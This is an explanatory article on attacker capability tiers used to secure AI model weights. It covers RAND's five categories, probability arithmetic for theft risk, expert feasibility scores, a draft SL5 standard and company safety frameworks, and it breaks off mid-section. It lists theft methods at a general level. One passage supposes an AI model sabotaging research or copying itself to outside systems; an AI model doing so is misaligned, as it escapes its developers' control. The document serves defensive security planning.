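# Attacker capability tiers in AI weight security and misuse assessments, and whether probabilities can be put on them

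## Attacker tiers and the numbers that can be attached to them

An attacker tier is a class of attackers or attacks, grouped by skill, money, time and access. A typical scale runs from amateurs through criminal groups to well-funded state operations. People who protect trained artificial intelligence (AI) models from theft use such scales to decide how much security they need. People who study AI misuse use them to ask who could do harm with a model's help that they could not do alone. The scale itself only ranks them from less to more capable. Specialists also attach scores, counts and sometimes probabilities to the tiers, and these numbers mean quite different things even when they look alike.

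### What there is to steal or misuse

The main target for a thief at an AI company is the model weights, the numbers that training repeatedly adjusts until the model performs its tasks well. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a joint assessment by more than 100 independent experts, defines weights as parameters that represent the strength of connections between nodes in a neural network. The weights of the largest models take up terabytes, but they are still data that someone can copy.

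*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) compares the cost of training a model with the cost of using one. Training reportedly cost 78 million dollars for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly 200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while producing about 750 words with a finished model cost an estimated half a cent or less. A thief avoids the training cost and can run the copy without the developer's controls, so nobody monitors its use or can switch it off. RAND counted at least one earlier leak, arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time.

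A person can misuse a model without stealing it, either through an ordinary account or by downloading weights that the developer has published. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that developers who publish weights can no longer observe or trace the model's use, and cannot take the release back. However, running and modifying the largest open models takes a lot of computing power and expertise, so Tse and colleagues expect the risk from these models to come mainly from well-resourced actors.

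### Why assessors sort by attacker

A defence that keeps out a hobbyist may not stop an intelligence service, and one that does costs far more and disrupts ordinary work. Developers therefore have to choose which attackers to defend against. RAND defined five operational capacity categories for this purpose, OC1 to OC5, and matched each with a security level intended to be likely to stop attackers in that category.

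Assessments of misuse start from what the attacker already has. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), by Carter Musheno of the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an actor's expertise, money, materials and staff as what brings it closer to causing harm. AI can add to these resources. For instance, it can explain uranium enrichment, but that hardly helps a novice build a weapon, because the novice still has no centrifuges. The same explanation might be of real use to a state that already has scientists and nuclear facilities.

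Uplift is how much better a person or group can do a task with an AI system than without it. An uplift study measures this by giving some people the AI system and comparing their results with those of a baseline group, such as people who have only the internet. The result applies to the kind of people who took part, so assessors have to say what kind of people they have in mind.

Zhang (2026) argues in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that misuse assessments routinely leave their assumptions about attackers implicit, inconsistent or ungrounded. Zhang proposes rating six attributes separately: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, infrastructure, money and time horizon. RAND instead combines such attributes into one scale, on which each category includes all the capacities of the categories below it. This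 makes comparison easy but loses some detail, as RAND acknowledges.

Ranking attackers by budget and headcount misses the access that insiders have. A lone employee would rank near the bottom of most scales on those two measures but near the top on access. In October 2026, for example, the US Department of Justice announced charges against an engineer at OpenAI (US Department of Justice, 2026, *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI*). The complaint alleges that he hid a recorder behind a television in an executive conference room. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights (Tucker, 2026, *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*).

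Security engineers ranked attackers before AI companies did. The industrial security standard IEC 62443 has four levels, which its publisher, IEC, says match countermeasures to "the strength of a potential adversary". Schneider Electric's *IEC 62443 Standard* describes them as ranging from an individual's mistakes to a nation-state campaign. The engineering site PERA objects in *What are Cyber Security Levels (SLs)* that such levels make it hard to compare a cyber risk with a corporation's other risks.

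### From a rank to a risk

The objection is fair, because a capability rank orders attackers but does not measure risk. A rank 4 attacker is more capable than a rank 2 attacker, but not necessarily twice as capable, and the rank does not show how many such attackers exist or whether any of them is interested. To estimate risk, an assessor needs three more numbers for each tier.

The tier population, *N*, is the number of actors in the tier who would attempt a given kind of attack. It excludes most people with the skills of a professional hacker, because they will never try to steal an AI model. The attempt rate, *a*, is the number of attacks one actor in the tier launches per year. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) treats *N* and *a* separately because AI could change them for different reasons. Better prospects may draw in more attackers,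 and faster tools may let each one attack more often.

The success probability, *p*, is the chance that one attempt by an attacker of a given tier succeeds against a stated defence. The definition specifies the defence because the same criminal group may have a good chance against one company and almost none against another.

A type distribution gives the probability that the next attacker belongs to each tier, with the probabilities summing to one. It doesn't include the number of attacks, so a company that faces ten attacks a year can have the same type distribution as one that faces ten thousand.

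With *N*, *a* and *p* for every tier, the expected number of successful attacks follows directly:

expected successes per year = the sum, over all tiers, of *N* × *a* × *p*

The chance of at least one success is easier to reach from the other side. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, so that the outcome of one carries no information about the outcome of another, the chance that they all fail is the product of these failure probabilities. Hence:

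chance of at least one success = 1 − the product, over all attempts, of (1 − *p*)

The expected number of successes is more useful when each success harms a new victim, as in most cybercrime. Murray and colleagues multiply it by the damage per success to get a risk. With stolen weights, the first theft may cause most of the damage, so the chance of at least one theft is often more useful.

### A worked example

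All the numbers in this table are invented. They describe one year of attempts to steal one company's model weights.

| Tier | Actors (*N*) | Attempts per actor (*a*) | Total attempts | Success probability (*p*) | Expected thefts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amateurs | 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 0.00001 | 0.1 |
| Criminal groups | 20 | 5 | 100 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| States | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The expected number of thefts is 0.6, and the chance of at least one is about 48%. The probability is lower because the expected number also counts second and third thefts. States make 0.02% of the attempts but account for two thirds of the expected thefts.

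If the estimate of two state attempts is off by a factor of two, the 48% could fall to about 34.5% (with one attempt) or rise to about 66.5% (with four). Doubling the amateurs' attempts, by adding ten thousand, raises it only to about 53%. An analyst who left out the states for lack of data would get 18%.

The number of state attempts is also the one outsiders have the least evidence about. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND concluded that an analysis based only on detected operations would systematically underestimate how feasible and how frequent advanced attacks are. A company may be able to count ten thousand clumsy attempts fairly well from its own logs and still miss both of the serious ones. So in this example, the number of state attempts matters most but is the least known,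 and collecting more data on clumsy attempts would hardly help.

Different inputs, such as uplift from AI, could change which tier accounts for the most expected thefts. If an AI hacking assistant multiplied the amateurs' success probability by ten, their expected thefts would rise from 0.1 to 1, well above the states' 0.4. The chance of at least one theft would rise to about 79%. No assistant could do the same for the states, because their success probability is already 0.2 and can increase at most fivefold.

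Uplift can change the other numbers too. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper on cyberattacks, uses "efficacy uplift" for a rise in the probability of success, "volume uplift" for a rise in the number of attacks, and "target uplift" for the ability to go after larger, more valuable and better defended victims. A matrix in *Threat Models* (2024), by Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, similarly separates expertise from scale for each tier. For a niche expert such as a cybercrime group, more expertise means reaching hardened targets, and more scale means targeted phishing in bulk.

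The independence assumption may not hold. If both state teams rely on the same unpatched flaw, either both get in or neither does, so the second attempt adds nothing to the chance of at least one theft. That chance is then about 34.5%, although expected thefts are still 0.6. The formulas also treat *a* and *p* as fixed, but an adaptive attacker chooses whether, where and how to attack after learning about the defence.

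### Conditional and unconditional claims

The claim "If a criminal group attacks this system, its chance of getting the weights is one in a thousand" is conditional. It gives the chance that an attacker of a given tier succeeds if it attacks, and leaves open how likely the attack is. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) say explicitly that their work in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* is conditional in this way. They extend RAND's framework from weights to the techniques behind AI models, and ask what protection an organisation would probably need to secure a given technique against an adversary of a given capability. They leave the organisation to decide which techniques are worth the expense.

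A conditional claim is enough for choosing security measures once someone has decided whom to defend against. A company can also test part of the claim by hiring a team to play the attacker, without knowing how many real attackers there are.

An unconditional claim concerns the total chance, or the expected amount, of harm over a period. Murray and colleagues want their method to support such claims, for example a percentage probability that annual cyber damage will exceed a certain sum. Such a figure is useful because it can be compared with a limit. They give the example of aviation, where US rules require that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing occur less than once per billion flight hours. No conditional claim about criminal groups could show that an AI company meets such a limit.

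The drawback is that the assessor needs numbers for every tier that matters. Sometimes an upper bound is enough, because a tier that adds almost nothing even on pessimistic assumptions doesn't need a close estimate. But leaving a tier blank counts it as zero in the sum, which is usually a bad estimate.

The two kinds of claim are easy to confuse. The company in the example could truthfully announce that an attempt by a criminal group fails 99.9% of the time, even though the chance of losing the weights within the year is close to one half. A reader of the announcement might wrongly conclude that the weights are safe.

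### Two readings of a type distribution

In the example, amateurs make roughly 98.99% of the attempts, criminal groups 0.99% and states 0.02%. These figures can be read as frequencies, the share of a year's attempts that came from each tier. Anyone who detects the attempts and traces them to the right attackers can check the shares by counting. The shares change if one counts actors or successful thieves instead of attempts. Criminal groups are only 0.2% of the actors, and states' expected share of the successful thieves is two thirds.

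On the other reading, the same figures express a degree of belief about who is behind the next attack on this company. That belief can reasonably differ from the past frequencies. A warning from an intelligence agency, or the launch of a model that outclasses its rivals, can be a good reason to think a state attacker is more likely this month, even though last year's records haven't changed.

Beliefs are harder to check. If an analyst puts a 0.02% probability on the next attacker being a state, and it is one, the analyst may have been wrong or just unlucky. The only way to check is to look at a track record, in which events forecast at 10% should happen about one time in ten. A useful record for 0.02% forecasts would need many thousands of correctly attributed attacks, and no company has that many for attempts to steal its weights.

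The arithmetic is the same on both readings, so an analyst can unintentionally present a belief as a measurement. Murray and colleagues guard against a related confusion in their methodology paper, where experts' ranges represent their uncertainty about a quantity, not its natural variation. Ranges matter here because an average can hide uncertainty. If an analyst finds one, two and four state attempts equally plausible, averaging the three results gives about a 50% chance of theft, almost the same as before. A reader who sees only that figure cannot tell that the analyst's estimates run from 34.5% to 66.5%.

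A type distribution also doesn't give a risk, on either reading, without the total. Weighting each tier's success probability by its share of attempts gives an average of about 0.006% per attempt. With 10,102 attempts a year, the expected number of thefts is 0.6 a year. With 100 attempts a year in the same proportions, it is 0.006.

The same four questions apply to any scale of attackers, whether it comes with expert scores, counts, probabilities or no numbers: what is the number, if any, where does it come from, how could anyone check it, and what decision could it support?

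## RAND's five attacker categories for the theft of model weights

Several recent works on AI security use RAND's operational capacity categories, which Sella Nevo and five co-authors set out in *Securing AI Model Weights*. Each category specifies the people, time and money behind an attack, and what the attackers have when they begin.

| Category | People | Time | Budget in dollars, up to | Starting position |
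|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise in security | Several days | 1,000 | No infrastructure, no access to the target |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One person who is broadly capable in security | Several weeks | 10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access |
| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | 1 million | Major attack infrastructure, no access; or an insider with few resources and a lot of access |
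| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, including spies and burglars as well as hackers | A year | 10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, power to intercept communications |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | 1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

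Each row describes the upper limit of its category, which covers operations "roughly less capable than or comparable to" that description. The budget rises unevenly, by a factor of 10 from OC1 to OC2, 100 from OC2 to OC3, 10 from OC3 to OC4 and 100 from OC4 to OC5. RAND describes the categories as thresholds along a continuum and leaves readers to choose the one that best fits the attack they are considering.

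The budgets understate what a state can do. RAND's example is a flaw in the Chrome browser that might cost 500,000 dollars to buy or develop. A state that already has one can use it again for very little, so ten million dollars buys much more for an intelligence agency than for a newcomer.

### Operations, not actors

The categories classify operations, so the same attacker can appear in more than one. An experienced hacker who sends one crude attack to thousands of companies is running an OC1 operation. A capable criminal group runs an OC2 operation when it makes an opportunistic attack on a low-priority target, and an OC3 operation when ten of its members spend months on a single company. According to RAND, the top cyber-capable nations can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only the handful of operations they care about most.

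The formula for expected thefts, *N* × *a* × *p*, uses one success probability per tier, but a state's chance of success depends on how much it commits to an operation. An analyst who uses RAND's categories should therefore count operations rather than states, and put one state's attempts in two rows if necessary.

The definitions are little help in counting attempts on AI companies. The only frequency in them, "more than 100 times a year", is a capacity across all targets worldwide, not a number of attempts on AI companies. RAND (2024) also cites a press report that US spy agencies carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011, again against targets of every kind. If a state's standard attempt fails and the government wants the weights badly enough, it can move the operation into a higher category by committing more people. The mix of categories that a company faces therefore depends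 partly on its own defences.

### From categories to security levels

Each category has a security level with the same number. RAND defines SL1 as a system that can "likely thwart" amateur attempts, and SL3 as one that can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insiders. The definitions of SL2 and SL4 are slightly weaker, requiring only that the system can likely thwart "most" OC2 or OC4 operations, respectively. SL5 has the weakest definition, a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" OC5 operations.

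RAND puts no number on "likely", "most" or "plausibly", and the choice of number makes a big difference. Most people would accept either 90% or 99% as a fair reading of "likely". Suppose a company at SL4 faces ten independent OC4 operations. If its defences have a 90% chance of stopping each one, the chance that at least one gets through is about 65%. If they have a 99% chance, it is about 10%.

RAND lists a benchmark set of measures for each security level (SL), and each level includes everything below it. SL1 is mostly ordinary good practice, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login. At SL2, the company keeps the weights only on servers, not on laptops. SL3 adds a programme against insider threats, software that lets staff use the weights without being able to copy them freely, and two independent layers of security. SL4 requires four layers, and hardware that limits how fast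 data can leave. SL5 requires eight layers, and the weights must be on a completely isolated network except when customers are using the model. In 2024, RAND judged that nobody could achieve SL5 yet.

### Scoring 38 ways to steal a model

To decide which security measures belong at which level, Nevo and colleagues listed 38 attack vectors, meaning methods that could bring a thief closer to the weights. These range from exploiting out-of-date software to bribery and military takeover. The researchers included a vector if they found evidence that it had worked in the real world, if several experts testified to uses that had never become public, or if most of the experts who commented thought it was new but likely to work.

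The researchers interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security. The others were six government national security specialists, six prominent figures from the security industry, four independent AI experts and two specialists in insider threats. Experts scored how feasible the attack vectors were for each attacker category, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). The researchers then showed the experts tentative scores, asked for corrections, and held workshops where they could debate each other.

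Most experts commented on fewer than half of the vectors, and RAND encouraged them to focus on the scores they thought were wrong. Some replied with ranges or in words. The published score is therefore what RAND calls a conceptual "center of mass" of opinion, rather than a mathematical average. RAND also disregarded any opinion that contradicted known cases, for example if an expert called a vector infeasible for criminals but criminals had used it several times.

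This procedure probably corrected some obvious mistakes. But it also favored the tentative scores, because an expert with no strong view could leave them unchanged, and leaving a score unchanged is weak evidence that the expert agreed with it.

RAND asked the experts to consider a single operation against an average technology company at SL1. If the attack vector consisted of overcoming a particular defence, such as tamper-proof hardware, they were to assume the company had that defence. An attack counted as a success if it directly helped the attacker towards the weights, even if further steps remained. Each score was for the actor in the category who was best at that kind of attack, and took into account whether the actor would be willing to go ahead, given the costs and risks, if the theft required that attack.

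These are seven of the 38 rows in RAND's table:

| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tricking staff (social engineering) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and exploiting a single flaw unknown to the software's maker | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Having a large stock of such flaws | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Placing a candidate in a job at the company | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
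| Reading secrets from a machine's physical traces, such as its radio emissions | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

RAND treats an attack vector as feasible for a category of attacker if it scores above 1. Measures against that vector go into the lowest security level whose matching category scores above 1. Bribery scores 1 for OC1 and OC2 but 4 for OC3, so measures against it belong at SL3, and a company that wants only SL2 doesn't need them.

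Across the whole table, the rule puts ten vectors at SL1, five at SL2, fourteen at SL3, eight at SL4 and one, military takeover, at SL5. But RAND's benchmark for SL5 is much stricter than the one for SL4 in ways unrelated to military takeover, so the rule can explain very little of the difference. Nearly all of it must come from the later rounds of consultation, in which experts considered how measures interact and how many spare layers a system needs. RAND acknowledges that this stage didn't follow a strict formula.

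### Reading the scores as probabilities

RAND defines its 1-to-5 scores as ranges of probability. According to a note to the table, 1 means up to a 20% chance of success, 2 means 20 to 40%, 3 means 40 to 60%, 4 means 60 to 80% and 5 means more than 80%. Using the midpoint of each range as *p* in the formula for expected thefts would be a mistake, mainly because the scores give the probability of a different event.

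A score gives the chance of completing one useful step, not of stealing the weights. If three vectors that each score 3 had exactly a 50% chance of working, independently of one another, a thief who needed all three would have a 12.5% chance of success, while a thief who needed only one of them to work would have an 87.5% chance. Real operations combine both patterns, and the table doesn't show which vectors depend on which. RAND notes that this analysis doesn't cover attackers' skill at combining vectors.

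The assumed victim is also much weaker than the companies that most need an estimate, and the table has no scores for attacks on a company that has already reached SL3 or SL4. Even for SL1, it isn't entirely clear whose chances the scores describe. The note to the table refers to "a single arbitrary actor" in the category, but the instructions to the experts specify the most capable one. The chances of these two actors could differ enormously in OC3, which includes both famous criminal gangs and disgruntled employees.

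Because a score reflects an attacker's willingness to try as well as its ability, an analyst can mistakenly count reluctance twice. Suppose a state could break into a data centre by force half the time, but would be willing to try in only one case in ten. The chance that it is both willing and successful is 5%, which gives a score of 1. If the analyst then multiplies this 5% by the number of actual attempts, reluctance counts again, because it has already kept that number low. Reluctance also affects many attack vectors at once. A government that wants to avoid a diplomatic crisis will hold back from both armed break-ins and extortion, so the analyst can't treat their chances as independent.

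The lowest band is the biggest problem for risk estimates because a score of 1 can mean 19%, 1% or one in a million. None of these probabilities triggers a defence under the above-1 rule. Each score is for a single operation. If an operation has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 10% over ten independent attempts and 63% over 100. If it has a 19% chance, the chance of at least one success is 88% over ten attempts. RAND warns that many attempts raise the overall likelihood, but the rule doesn't account for the number of attempts. OC1 attackers probably make the most attempts, and they have a score of 1 on 28 of the 38 vectors.

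Attempts that rely on the same tool or flaw aren't independent, so these figures are somewhat too high. The real chance that an amateur gets in through one of those 28 vectors may well be tiny, but the score can't show whether it is. Over thousands of attempts, someone will probably get in if the chance is one in a thousand, but probably not if it is one in a million.

A company could come fairly close to checking the scores for the lower categories by hiring people to attack it. The definition of OC3, ten experienced professionals with several months and a million dollars, is nearly specific enough to hire from, and the SL3 benchmark already requires an attack by a well-funded outside team. A handful of such tests would expose a very bad defence, but they can't show that a defence is very good. A system that lets one attack in four through would still stop ten in a row about 6% of the time,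 and those ten tests could cost ten million dollars. The highest category can't be tested this way, because no company can hire 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge.

### Disagreement about the strongest attackers

The experts agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5. They differed little about purely digital attacks such as stolen passwords. They disagreed widely about physical break-ins, supply chain attacks and human spies, and especially about whether attackers have large stocks of unknown software flaws. Most agreed that nobody knew how feasible AI-specific attacks were.

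RAND found the same pattern when it asked its experts about defences. They largely agreed on the benchmarks for SL1 and SL2, and argued about details at SL3. At higher levels, some held that the SL3 benchmark was already enough to stop every attacker, while others claimed that no system could ever be a significant hurdle to an OC5 operation.

A centre of mass, like any average, hides this kind of split. For a risk estimate, it would be better to publish both camps' numbers and calculate the result separately from each, which RAND's single scores don't allow. The scores are also least reliable for state operations, which accounted for two thirds of the expected thefts in the worked example.

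RAND thinks its assessments are more likely to understate the threat than overstate it, because state attackers probably have methods that none of the experts know about, and attacks that are hard today may become easy. The scores apply to 2024, and RAND marks social engineering, password cracking and all five AI-specific vectors as liable to change very rapidly.

AI tools also blur the category definitions. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, expects AI models to increasingly empower adversaries with fewer resources. If one person with 1,000 dollars can soon do what used to take a team, an analyst has to decide whether that person still belongs in OC1. Classifying by budget and headcount keeps the person in OC1 but leaves the OC1 scores out of date, while classifying by capability moves the person to a higher category, whose headcount no longer fits. Either choice could work, but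 two companies that choose differently will mean different things by "secure against OC1".

### Insiders on a single scale

RAND puts insiders, who have little money but a lot of access, in OC3 with the criminal syndicates. The definition's example is a senior member of the research team, who might need no hacking tools.

RAND groups these two kinds of attacker together because robust protection against either takes a similar level of investment, although the measures overlap only in part. The SL3 benchmark therefore includes both sets of measures. This is sensible for planning a defence, but it means that OC3, unlike the other categories, groups attackers by the investment needed to stop them rather than by what they can do.

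Because each score is for the most capable actor in the category, the OC3 column may describe a syndicate in one row and an insider in the next, and there may be no real attacker with all the abilities in the column. Putting syndicates and insiders in one category also conflicts with RAND's rule that each category includes all the capacities of those below it. If OC4 included everything in OC3, a foreign intelligence service would always have the access of a senior researcher. But RAND gives OC4 only a 3 for placing a candidate in a job, which means it expects such a service to fail at this about half the time.

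The threat model for SL2 leaves out insiders, although RAND warns that they are among the biggest risks for a system at that level. A company that stops at SL2 because it thinks no criminal syndicate is interested in its models may not notice that it has also decided not to defend itself against its own staff.

For a risk estimate, it would be better to split OC3 into two rows, one for syndicates and one for insiders. It is hard to find out how many syndicates might attack an AI company, but the company can count the insiders who can reach the weights from its own access list, and it can change that list. Some of RAND's experts insisted on cutting the list to the low tens of people, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. If everyone on the list were equally likely to steal, cutting it from 300 people to 30 would reduce the expected number of insider attempts by a factor of ten.

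### From weights to ideas

An insider can also take knowledge away without copying a file. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues apply the five categories to algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that improve AI systems. Some of the most valuable insights are short enough to leak in an overheard phone call. The researchers list 44 attack vectors, including 38 from the framework for weights and six they added, such as drawing an insight out of someone in conversation, reading a screen over a researcher's shoulder, and learning from former employees.

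The researchers gathered evidence from eight interviews and a two-day workshop with 20 experts in San Francisco in May 2025. Ten of the experts attended in person and ten took part remotely in their own time. The researchers asked them yes-or-no questions about whether an attack was feasible and whether a defence could mitigate it, then combined the answers and converted them to a five-point scale. They used the results to calculate "gap scores", which compare the attackers' perceived capability with the perceived strength of the defences. A gap suggests that a security level is too weak if it favours the attackers, or stricter than necessary if it favours the defences.

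Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe this as an adaptation of the 2024 method, but their scores measure how many experts agree that an attack is feasible, and shouldn't be read as probabilities of success. If all 20 experts think an attack would work half the time and therefore call it feasible, a score based on the share of yes answers would be 5, whereas the 2024 definition would make it 3. If ten experts are certain that the attack works and ten are certain that it doesn't, the share of yes answers gives a middling score, even though no expert thinks the chance of success is middling.

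The mix of experts also matters more when each has one vote. Experts with a traditional cybersecurity background questioned whether expensive physical measures, such as soundproofing and shielded rooms, were worth it, while those from the intelligence world mostly considered them essential against states. A workshop with more intelligence experts would probably have produced different scores.

The experts judged several vectors feasible for attackers in every category, even OC1, and this finding doesn't depend on fine differences between scores. The vectors included exposed passwords, badly configured systems, former employees and compromised software components. Sorting attackers by capability is less useful when even the weakest can succeed. The 2024 table, by contrast, gave OC1 only a 1 for attacks through code that the company builds into its own software. The change could come from the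 new question format, from the fact that insights are stored on many more machines than weights are, or from two years of change in hacking.

The report's conditional framing leaves out how likely the theft of an insight is and how much damage it would do. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest that a company might reasonably aim for level 4 for its weights and only level 2 for its insights if it judges that the weights are more likely to be targeted. To make that judgement, the company needs its own view of what attackers want.

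A company also needs to know what it would give up. The measures at the highest security level for insights include a ban on remote work, travel restrictions and on-site living quarters. To decide whether these are worthwhile, the company needs at least a rough idea of how probable an OC5 attack is, as well as how capable such an attacker would be.

### The SL5 standard

RAND offered its benchmarks as a starting point, not as a standard. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, has begun to write a standard for the top level. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, its participants include decision-makers from AI companies, national security leaders, data centre operators and chip providers. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published version 0.1 of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in March 2026 and labelled it a preliminary draft.

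The draft's main attacker is OC5, with the same 1,000 people and billion dollars. The draft adds that such an attacker might target a company close to fully automating AI research, because the company's models would be worth more for building the next generation than for serving customers. Besides its weights, the company must protect its research, its software, the data that goes into its models and the outputs that a rival could learn from. It must prevent tampering and disruption as well as theft.

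The draft gives specifications where RAND listed goals. It adds requirements to NIST SP 800-53, the US government's general catalogue of security controls. The weights sit in enclaves inside a network with no outside connection. Traffic between buildings passes through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one isn't enough to expose the traffic. Two authorised people must be present at all times in the areas that hold protected information, and windows are forbidden unless safety rules require them.

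An auditor can check all of these, which is an improvement on "likely thwart". But finding two encryption devices confirms only that the company followed the standard, and an OC5 operation might still succeed. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether any long-distance connection can be made safe from a state, and whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help. They describe SL5 as a posture that "could plausibly thwart" top-priority operations, and they give no probability either.

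For a few measures, simple arithmetic can replace expert opinion. The draft requires a physical limit on how fast data can leave an enclave. Suppose, for illustration, that the weights fill one terabyte and the limit is one megabit per second. An attacker in any category, from OC1 to OC5, would then need about 93 days to send the weights out through that connection, even with control of every computer inside. This doesn't cover a thief who carries out a disk or finds another channel, but defenders can know how long they have to notice a theft through this connection.

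The draft also treats AI models as possible insiders, because a model might sabotage research or try to copy itself to an outside system. It has no measures specifically for this threat yet, but Thiergart and colleagues expect the defences against states to cover much of it.

The task force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. The first version therefore concentrates on things that take years, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. A company can decide to make these preparations on fairly weak evidence. It only has to think an OC5 attack in 2029 is likely enough to justify the cost of keeping the option open, and it can do that without knowing the probability. Switching to SL5 requires a better estimate because it would disrupt daily work.

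### The case for a rough shared scale

RAND argues for the categories mostly as an aid to communication. General security frameworks have moved away from fixed levels and let each organisation define its own needs, which RAND accepts makes the frameworks easier to tailor. But without a common reference, different organisations "can reach wildly different conceptions" of what robust security takes. This may be acceptable when a company risks only its own money. If a stolen model could harm the public, one security team's peculiar views affect everyone, and governments need some way to discuss them with the company. RAND also designed the levels to fit the safety commitments that AI companies were already publishing.

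A regulator can do very little with a company's claim to be secure against "sophisticated attackers". If the company claims SL3 instead, the regulator can ask about the access list, the insider programme and the two independent layers. The company may have good reasons to do some things differently, but if it falls short on most of the SL3 measures, its claim is probably false. The regulator can establish this without settling whether an attack has a 10% or a 30% chance of succeeding.

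RAND acknowledges that a single scale loses detail and that a fixed list of measures can distract a company from its own particular weaknesses. RAND also points out that the levels match measures to the attackers those measures would probably stop, but don't determine how much security a model needs. Someone else has to decide which attacker the model should be protected against.

*AI Integrity* (2026), a report on hidden backdoors and secret loyalties in AI models, uses the SL4 and SL5 attackers to define two levels of its proposed voluntary standards against tampering. The definitions still apply, since a team of 100 people with ten million dollars has the same resources whether it wants to copy a model or corrupt it. But RAND's feasibility scores don't apply to tampering, because its experts scored only methods of theft. RAND deliberately left out the poisoning of training data, an obvious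 way to plant a backdoor. Scores for tampering would require new judgments from experts.

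## The attackers named in company safety frameworks and the EU code

RAND leaves others to decide which attackers a particular model needs protection from. AI companies decide this in safety frameworks, which are published policies that list the dangerous capabilities a company tests for and the safeguards it adds when a model has them. The frameworks in force in late 2026 include Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). In August 2026, OpenAI promised to revise its framework in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*.

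The European Union's July 2025 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice calls for the same kind of framework. Companies sign the code voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI (2026) has published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit the code and a similar Californian law.

| Framework | Whose uplift counts, for chemical and biological weapons | Whom the weights need protection from | Left out |
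|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with "basic technical backgrounds"; for novel weapons, "a well-resourced team" | Opportunistic thieves at first, rising to "top-tier states" as models improve | Developers under a shared safety regime; under its 2025 security standard, sophisticated insiders |
| OpenAI | "Novice" actors; for novel weapons, "an expert" | The thresholds call for security controls without naming a thief | States, in the threshold for known weapons |
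| Google DeepMind | "Low to medium resourced actors" | Insiders and "well-resourced non-state external actors" | States, unless the model can fully automate AI research |
| EU code | Malicious actors in general | Insiders and non-state outsiders, plus any others the company expects | Nobody by name |

### Novices, experts and well-funded teams

OpenAI defines a novice as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background". A model reaches the company's High threshold if it gives such people meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. In its equivalent threshold, Anthropic gives an undergraduate science or engineering degree as an example of a basic background. Neither company means a complete beginner, although Fortune (2025) wrote that OpenAI was concerned about people with "little to no scientific expertise", a far larger group than the framework's definition covers.

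Google DeepMind classifies people by resources, while OpenAI classifies them by training. A biology graduate with ten million dollars is a novice by OpenAI's definition, but probably not a "low to medium resourced" actor by Google DeepMind's. An experienced virologist with no money probably fits Google DeepMind's category but is not a novice. The two companies could therefore test the same model on different people and correctly report different results.

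OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds for novel weapons assume different attackers. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole engineering process without human intervention. Anthropic's threshold concerns a team that lacks an expert but might have millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from leading programmes. The model would replace one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit. Google DeepMind has no expert threshold for these weapons. It has a lower threshold for the same low to medium resourced actors, set at significant rather than severe harm.

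The companies also measure uplift from different starting points. OpenAI compares the model with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind compares it with a world without generative AI. For novel weapons, Anthropic suggests comparing it with the best AI models of 2023. A later baseline makes the same model look less helpful, because the attacker already has better tools.

None of the three companies defines a cyber threshold by the attacker's skill. Anthropic's table of thresholds has no row for cyberattacks, and OpenAI's cyber thresholds describe what the model can do. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI concluded that its Astra model had reached the Critical level. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them "without a person guiding each step". The less guidance a model needs, the less its users' skill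 indicates how dangerous they are, and the more their access and motives matter.

### Which thieves count

Google DeepMind recommends what it calls Security Level 2+ for models that could help with weapons, cyberattacks or mass manipulation. This level is RAND's SL2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. It isn't designed to stop states, and the company gives a different reason in each area.

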